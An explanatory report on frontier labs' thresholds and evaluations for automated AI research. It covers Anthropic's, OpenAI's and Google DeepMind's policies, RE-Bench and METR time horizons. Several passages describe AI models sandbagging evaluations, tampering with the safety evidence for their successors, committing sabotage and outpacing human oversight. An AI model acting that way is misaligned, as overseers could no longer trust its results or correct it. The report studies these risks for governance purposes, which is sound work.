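# Do AI labs' evaluations track progress toward automated AI research, and can they guide release and pacing decisions?

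## What is automated AI research, and why do labs test for it?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are openly working toward it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that one was "a few years away". The labs also treat it as a source of catastrophic risk. They test their models for the relevant abilities, and their safety policies set precautions based on the results.

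### The work and its inputs

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, divide AI research into four steps. Researchers first come up with ideas, such as a technique that might improve a model or a guess at the cause of some odd behaviour, and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. The third step is running the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large experiment has to be spread across many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in. Finally, the researchers analyse the results and use them to come up with new ideas.

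AI has advanced unevenly across these steps. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its own Claude models, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. The paper argues that an AI that only carries out other people's ideas could still drive progress, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether present training methods can produce good research judgement.

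AI progress depends on three inputs. Research labour is the thinking, coding and checking done by people or by AI systems in their place. Experiment compute is the chip time used to test ideas, usually on models much smaller than the final product. Training compute is the chip time used for the large run that produces a new model. Automation directly adds only to labour, and automated researchers run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments or training.

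Much of the benefit of research comes through better algorithms, which let a lab get more out of the same chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the old result with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

### Doing tasks, speeding up researchers, speeding up progress

In public discussion, people often conflate three claims about AI and AI research, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

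One claim is that AI can do research tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged roughly 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. This is superhuman skill at one well-defined task, but Anthropic warns against treating these speedups as gains in real-world training speed.

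Another claim is that AI speeds up researchers. The usual measure is labour uplift, or how many times faster they do their own work with AI help. Uplift depends on how much of their working day they spend on tasks AI does well, and on how long they take to explain tasks to the AI, wait for it and check its output.

The claim that matters most for risk is that AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, so that models improve faster. The steps that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole process, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If a fifth of a project's time goes to steps that AI cannot shorten, the project can never go more than five times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it, and staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Scarce compute for experiments can also be a bottleneck, so how much a given labour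 uplift adds to progress depends on how well extra labour can substitute for compute.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation, such as a lab buying many more chips. The threshold in Anthropic's policy therefore requires both a faster pace and a plausible case that AI's own research work is the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

### Recursive self-improvement

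If AI can speed up AI progress, each advance may help produce the next. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates an even better one, and so on. In practice, AI systems would find better algorithms, the lab would use them to train a better model, and that model would work on the next set of algorithms. This loop speeds up only if each gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. It could also stall or be limited by the supply of chips and electricity.

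The idea was abstract for decades, but Conitzer thinks AI's current abilities in programming, mathematics and long stretches of independent work have made it plausible. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models there as largely automated, with people still directing the experiments. In mid-2026 Anthropic considered a stall in progress unlikely and thought the evidence pointed to a period in which AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. The stage after that is the closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors and the availability of compute sets the pace.

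Anthropic regularly publishes a report on catastrophic risk from its models. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), describes the most acute version of the threat as a shift to super-exponential progress, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. It puts the result at "something like a 10³–10¹⁰× effective scaleup within a year". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the passage in his *Anthropic Risk Report*. A 1,000-fold effective scaleup is as much improvement as the old methods would have achieved with 1,000 times more training computation. Spread evenly over a year, that is a doubling about every five weeks, while a 10-billion-fold scaleup is a doubling every eleven days.

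This range spans seven powers of ten, too wide to be much of a forecast, but it does show that the feared event is far above the threshold in Anthropic's policy. That threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the company regards as a potential early warning.

### Why labs count this as a risk

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic's best guess was that automated research and development was the threat most likely to have globally transformative effects. It rated the risk from its models at the time as very low because they were far from able to do all of that work. It had no agreed estimate of how likely the larger harms would be once AI could do nearly all of the work, but called them "at least plausible".

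Part of the worry is that automated AI research could move too fast for people and institutions to keep up. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people can review. People who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. If each new model is a bigger jump than the last, each decision to build one carries higher stakes. Legislatures, regulators and workers take years to adapt, however fast the labs move. Safety research may also lag behind, because safety is harder to measure than capability, and AI systems can most easily improve what they can measure.

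Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that the labs' intention to hand AI development to AI necessarily means less and less human oversight. "Necessarily" is too strong on the evidence so far. Chan and colleagues list effects that could increase oversight: AI agents leave extensive logs, labs can monitor them more continuously than any human employee would accept, and automation can free researchers to do more checking. They also point out that a lab under competitive pressure may well use the freed time to make models more capable.

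Automated AI research could also concentrate power. Anthropic gives the example of an authoritarian regime that gains a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turns it into a lead in science, surveillance and war. Power could become concentrated within a single company too. Today a lab needs the cooperation of many researchers, who can object, resign or warn the public. If it needed only a few, a handful of people would make decisions about dangerous capabilities with little to check them.

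Another risk is that the AI systems doing the research are misaligned, meaning that they act on aims or habits their developers would reject. A model working inside a lab could influence how the lab trains its successors and tamper with the evidence used to judge their safety. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its models were already in such a position, heavily relied on and with extensive access to sensitive assets, though it argued that they would not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic says that even without a deliberate plot, the rare misbehaviour of present models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. It also says that capable, well-aligned models might instead solve alignment problems that people have failed to solve.

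Critics find this threat model underdeveloped. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic says too little about what would happen once AI builds AI, and argues that harm could be unbounded even without dangerous goals in the models or extreme acceleration. Conitzer argues that the field lacks even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

### Capability evaluations and if-then commitments

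A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveys the practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The approach that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is no more capable, it should add little risk. Developers can also test for a skill that a particular harm requires, or simulate a large part of the dangerous activity from beginning to end. All of these methods depend on the model performing as well as it can. A poor prompt can hide an ability, and a model can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

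Test results feed into if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework all connect capability levels to safeguards in roughly this way. Among other measures, Anthropic plans to have a comprehensive log of all critical AI development activity by the time its models reach the threshold for automated research, with AI systems searching the log for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Labs make these commitments in advance because a lab with a finished model and a rival close behind has a strong incentive to conclude that the danger is tolerable.

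Most evaluations of this kind can only rule a capability out. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, describes an internal suite of research tasks whose designer judged that a score of 0.6 corresponds to an entry-level researcher. To automate a lab's research, a model must at least be able to do such a researcher's work, so a model that scores well below 0.6 is very unlikely to be capable of that automation.

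Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, which meant that this test could no longer support the reassuring conclusion that the model was unable to replace an entry-level researcher. The score did not show that the model could do so, because the tasks were scaled-down projects, and real research jobs include long, ambiguous assignments, which staff found the model handled poorly. Anthropic relied instead on other evidence, including a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also noted that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question.

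To rule a capability in, a lab needs different evidence, either that AI systems are actually doing the jobs or that progress has measurably sped up, with a good case that AI caused it. A lab can fall in a wide zone between the two, where it can show neither that the danger is absent nor that it has arrived. Anthropic was in that zone by August 2026, as far as task-based tests were concerned. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Another weakness of the rule-out argument is that it concerns full replacement of human researchers, and progress could accelerate dramatically while people still do an essential part of the work.

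### Who does the measuring

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run most of the tests on their own models and decide what to do about the results. Anthropic has published the most about automated research, so much of the public evidence concerns its Claude models.

METR is the main outside evaluator in this area. It is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR also reviews Anthropic's risk assessments with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This access comes with limits on what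 METR can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can read the conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning.

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the field as a whole. Its capability index, the ECI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model so that researchers can plot progress over time. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

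### A risk that can arise before release

Labs built much of their safety practice around misuse, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. Release is the natural checkpoint for that threat because outsiders cannot misuse a model until they can use it or steal it, and the lab can add filters and monitoring before it opens access.

Automated research has no such checkpoint. A model speeds up its developer's work as soon as the developer's staff start using it, whether or not it is ever released to the public. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers one such model, "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and is for internal use only. Axios quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model. Keeping such a model private prevents misuse by customers but does not change its effect on the lab's own research. It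 may also widen the lab's lead over competitors and leave outsiders with less information.

Precautions therefore have to start earlier. Anthropic now reviews models before deploying them internally, and it first gave Model 2 a limited trial in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the change but notes that this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. He thinks the main review should arguably come before a model is widely used inside the company, since that may be the most dangerous stage.

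## Which thresholds have the labs set?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that includes thresholds for automated AI research. Some thresholds are based on whose jobs a model could do, one on how much a model helps researchers, and others on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold three times since March 2025 and published reasons for the changes, so its policy shows most clearly why such a threshold is hard to define.

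### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for "Automated R&D in key domains" covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Examples include energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it expects models to be strong in that field, finds it easier to assess than the others, and thinks faster AI progress could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

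Models can reach the threshold by either of two routes. Under the first, replacement, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic does not have to actually hand the work over to the models. The bar is still very high, because a model that could do 95% of the research staff's work but needed people for the rest would not meet it.

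The other route is acceleration. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities as a whole improve at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, so that progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

Progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baseline rates. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect now if AI were contributing little to AI research. The second is the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. Requiring three generations prevents one unusually large jump between models from setting the second rate.

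An invented example shows why the second part matters. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold a year for three model generations, before AI helped much with research. A chip shortage then cuts the growth that people could achieve alone to threefold a year, and AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since ninefold growth would have taken two years without it. But models are improving no faster than they used to, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting the speedup from AI, leaving the pace of progress steady.

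The policy leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation caused a doubling, so the condition on cause is easier to meet than the condition on pace. The policy also names no measure of "aggregate capabilities". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

### Why double the rate means 81-fold

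Anthropic defines a doubled rate of AI progress as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would deliver in two. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain in effective compute rather than doubling it. Anthropic's example starts from a baseline year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, multiplying effective compute by 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, a lab would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in one year.

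Doubling the pace of progress from a baseline of ninefold a year means an 81-fold gain in effective compute each year, which shortens its doubling time from about 3.8 months to about 1.9 months. An 18-fold gain equals only about 1.3 years of baseline progress, so a lab that achieved it in a year would be moving roughly 30% faster than before.

With the same numbers, automation might have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress for overall progress to double. If compute keeps growing threefold a year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

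The ninefold gain in one year is only an illustration. The size of the required gain depends heavily on the actual baseline, which Anthropic does not state in the policy.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from March 2025, split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

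Each level required safeguards. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a standard meant to stop non-state attackers. It also had to write an affirmative case, an argument, backed by evidence, that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. At AI R&D-5, it needed at least security against state-level attackers, and it expected to need an affirmative case too.

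Anthropic said it would consider AI R&D-5 reached if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated that, in that period, effective compute had grown 4.2-fold a year from increased training compute, 2.8-fold from better algorithms, and threefold from improvements made after the main training run. Multiplying these gives about 35-fold a year. Two such years give 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

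A doubled rate of progress meant roughly a 1,000-fold gain in the 2025 policy and means an 81-fold gain in the 2026 example because the assumed baselines differ. Outsiders could calculate the 2025 measure more easily because it used a fixed historical period. But read literally, it required no evidence that AI was responsible for the progress. If a rival had bought enough chips, the world's most capable model could have passed the threshold without any automation.

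Under version 2.1, Anthropic also promised to act as though a model had crossed the thresholds unless it could show that the model was far enough below them. It could rule out both research thresholds by showing that the model fell short of an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

By early 2026, the lower level was becoming difficult to rule out. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling the threshold out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report did much of what the affirmative case was meant to do, although Anthropic had not found that the model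 crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold. Anthropic would consider it crossed once a model could bring about as much AI progress in one year as the field had made in two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic moved its concern about misaligned models to a separate threshold, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to carry out catastrophic sabotage, regardless of how good they are at research. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research. The July version repeats this acknowledgement but adds no such threshold.

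The 2026 versions also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic previously promised to treat a model as over the research threshold if it could not show otherwise, so it had to take the stronger precautions when tests were inconclusive. It now considers the threshold met if it determines that its models meet one of the definitions, and it has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report.

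Readers soon found an ambiguity in version 3.0. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves, or only doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. Anthropic said it meant the former. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced the two routes, replacement and acceleration, and the 81-fold example. It also dropped the 2018–2024 baseline. Progress now had to be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. This comparison comes closer to measuring what AI adds, but nobody can observe how fast a lab would have progressed without AI.

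In July, version 3.4 added the fastest extended rate as a second baseline. It also changed the April wording that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration to "seems likely to lead". Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The reasoning behind the July change is sound if the only aim is to detect a runaway loop, since progress at a steady pace is not one, however much of the work AI does. But several dangers of automated research, such as the loss of human oversight, could arise while AI did most of the work and the overall pace stayed the same. Unless the models could replace the entire research staff, Anthropic's research threshold would not be met, and the company would have to rely on the separate threshold for misaligned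 systems.

The added baseline also lets outsiders partly check the threshold again, because they can observe past progress but not a hypothetical rate. Anthropic still has to decide when AI's contributions became significant and take its baseline from before that point. If it sets that date late, the baseline may include model generations that AI had already sped up, which would raise the threshold.

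### What Anthropic plans to do, and what it recommends to others

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated research threshold, it plans to:

- complete "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers in the world;
- keep a complete, AI-searched log of critical development work, partly to catch training that conflicts with the published principles for Claude;
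- assess the models' behaviour systematically, using interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and exercises in which staff try to fool the company's own auditing methods;
- get its internal team to the point where it is better at finding ways around the models' safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to look for them; and
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one expert and disinterested outside party.

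In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic expects this to require roughly level 4 on the five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, which means protecting against most operations by leading state hacking units. The argument should also cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access, and the recommended controls apply even to the developer's chief executive.

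A developer should also argue that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic recommends an especially high standard of evidence for this argument. By this point, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate its results.

Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of work to do, so the company could complete every project on its list and still be unable to make the strong argument that its industry recommendations call for. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, or guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the company's unilateral commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of safety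 goals that Anthropic can revise and does not treat as hard commitments.

Some of this work is going ahead regardless of the threshold, so crossing it would change less than one might expect from the list. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the planned security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

Crossing the threshold would have two further effects. Anthropic calls a model that does so "highly capable", and if a Risk Report on such a model has significant redactions, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Crossing would also activate two conditional promises to delay development and deployment. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no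 longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic promises no delay in a close race where at least one competitor has weak precautions, because it dropped its earlier unconditional commitment in version 3.0.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose risks anyway.

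### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, each with a High and a Critical level: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This version made self-improvement a separate category because OpenAI saw a distinct danger in a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". OpenAI also requires that evaluations can closely track the danger in every such category. This is a demanding condition for self-improvement, because OpenAI describes that risk as hard to track.

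OpenAI was revising the framework by August 2026. The revision followed signs that its Astra model was nearing the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI still assessed its newest models against both levels in their safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold concerns help to researchers, so it is closest to labour uplift. OpenAI could cross it with no measurable change in the rate of AI progress, for example if chips for experiments were scarce. The fixed 2024 comparison keeps the threshold from rising as staff get used to better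 tools.

A High rating in self-improvement requires only that OpenAI have security controls that meet its High standard. For cybersecurity, a High rating also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The framework's main table doesn't require these safeguards for self-improvement, but elsewhere OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to a High rating in any category. OpenAI treats High as a point by which it should have made significant progress on the much larger investments needed for Critical.

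OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had met the High level for self-improvement, the first of its externally deployed models to do so (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. The finding covers only models released outside the company, so it does not establish when an internal model first reached the level.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, intended to give early warning, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). That pace must be sustainable for several months.

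OpenAI's fivefold threshold is far higher than Anthropic's doubling. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, a year at five times the normal rate would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000, compared with 81 for a year at double the rate. OpenAI's lagging indicator would also confirm the danger late. If OpenAI waited for three months of progress at the fivefold pace, its models would already have advanced as much as they would have in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

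Early warning therefore depends on recognising a superhuman research scientist, and OpenAI gives no test for one. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the framework for not distinguishing such a scientist from models that are already superhuman at narrow research tasks. The distinction matters because a model can excel at those tasks and still have poor judgement about research goals. The essay also notes that in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. It mainly proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed the line.

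As written, Critical has the strongest consequence in any of the three policies. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework did not specify them, so OpenAI would have to write the conditions for ending its own halt. The essay describes this gap as especially important. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, in another category, cybersecurity, and that it required stronger safeguards.

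OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation in machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

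The acceleration level is similar to Anthropic's second route but has no numerical threshold. The February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the September version refers only to historical rates. The level also requires the acceleration to have happened already, whereas Anthropic can act on acceleration that it expects. The automation level is similar to Anthropic's replacement route, with a tighter limit on cost. "Any team" is ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model could reach this level long before it could replace a whole research staff.

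Google DeepMind recommends security around RAND's level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. Like Anthropic, it presents these as recommendations for the whole field, because one company's security does little to protect the world if others leave equally capable models exposed. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced research levels, so some precautions apply before any public release.

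### The thresholds side by side

Labs' thresholds for automated AI research can require very different amounts of acceleration. A lab whose automated researchers doubled the pace of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's acceleration level. Under OpenAI's framework, it could still be at High, with no obligation to halt, because Critical requires a fivefold pace or a superhuman research scientist. At all three companies, employees decide whether their own company's model has crossed the threshold.

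| Threshold | What the lab measures | Baseline | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Whether models could replace all research scientists and engineers | Cost of the human staff, within a factor of five | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned security, logging and alignment work; outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
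| Anthropic, acceleration | Whether capabilities improve at double the rate, plausibly due in substantial part to automation | Both the expected rate without significant AI help and the fastest such rate over at least three model generations | Same | Same |
| OpenAI, High | Help equivalent to a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher | Researchers' work in 2024 | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | High-standard security controls |
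| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024, for the speed test | Same | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Substantially faster AI progress through use of the model | Historical rates, with no set multiple | Internal governance bodies | Recommended security around RAND level 3; safety review |
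| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | Full automation of any AI research team's work | Roughly the cost of the human team | Same | Recommended security around RAND level 4; safety review, including for large-scale internal use |

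## What do tests on research tasks show?

The labs' thresholds concern entire research staffs or a company's overall rate of progress, but a test can only cover particular tasks. By late 2026, the best models beat human experts on research tasks with a clear goal and a quick, reliable score, so many tests can no longer show that a model is safely below a threshold. The models did much worse on open-ended work, such as inventing a new training method or planning a study.

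### How a research test works

A research test gives a model a problem, such as making a training program run faster, and a computer environment with the code, data and chips needed to work on it. A scoring rule turns the result into a number. Human experts attempt the same problem as a baseline, and both they and the model get a fixed amount of time or computation. A lab that wants to use the test in its safety policy also needs a cut-off, which is a score that it believes any model over the policy's threshold would reach. For example, Anthropic set a cut-off of 0.6 on its internal research suite, a score meant to match an entry-level researcher.

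RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, set the pattern for many later tests. It has seven machine-learning problems. In one, participants must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) without changing what the script does. In another, they use small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run too large for them to try. Participants start with a weak but working solution, which scores 0. A strong solution prepared in advance scores 1, and participants can score higher.

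METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong solution in 24%, so the problems were hard but manageable in a working day.

Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, split into separate attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents had an early lead because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but people gained more from extra time. An "expert level" threshold therefore means little unless it specifies a time limit.

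Google DeepMind used RE-Bench in 2025 to test its Gemini 2.5 models for the research abilities covered by its safety framework. Models have since become far better at this kind of work, as the rapid gains on Anthropic's similar code-speedup test show. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's performance in a version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

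The same format can measure people working with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This measurement is closer to labour uplift than a model's own score is, because it includes the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its work. But the pilot compares two models on a single task that is very easy to score, so it cannot show how much either model speeds up an ordinary week of research.

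### Time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a common unit.

METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task, then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

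P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. For users who need 80% reliability, its horizon would be only one hour.

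People often misread time horizons. METR (2026) explains that a time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work independently. The AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart of these results as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, a much broader claim than the measurements can support.

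The estimates are also imprecise. METR calculates a range for each one by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an 11-fold 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the method can measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are long enough to test models in that range. METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When a model passes nearly everything, the result depends on a handful of the longest tasks.

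With k at 1 in the formula above, a model with a 60-hour horizon would pass about 79% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 200-hour horizon about 93%. On five such tasks, the better model would average less than one extra success, so METR would struggle to tell the two apart. Drawing more random samples does not help, because they all come from the same set of tasks. This is why METR's "at least 16 hours" is best read as a floor.

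Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview's true horizon is probably above 40 hours, because Anthropic reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert longer than that. The estimate may be right, but three tasks are too few to establish a 50% success rate.

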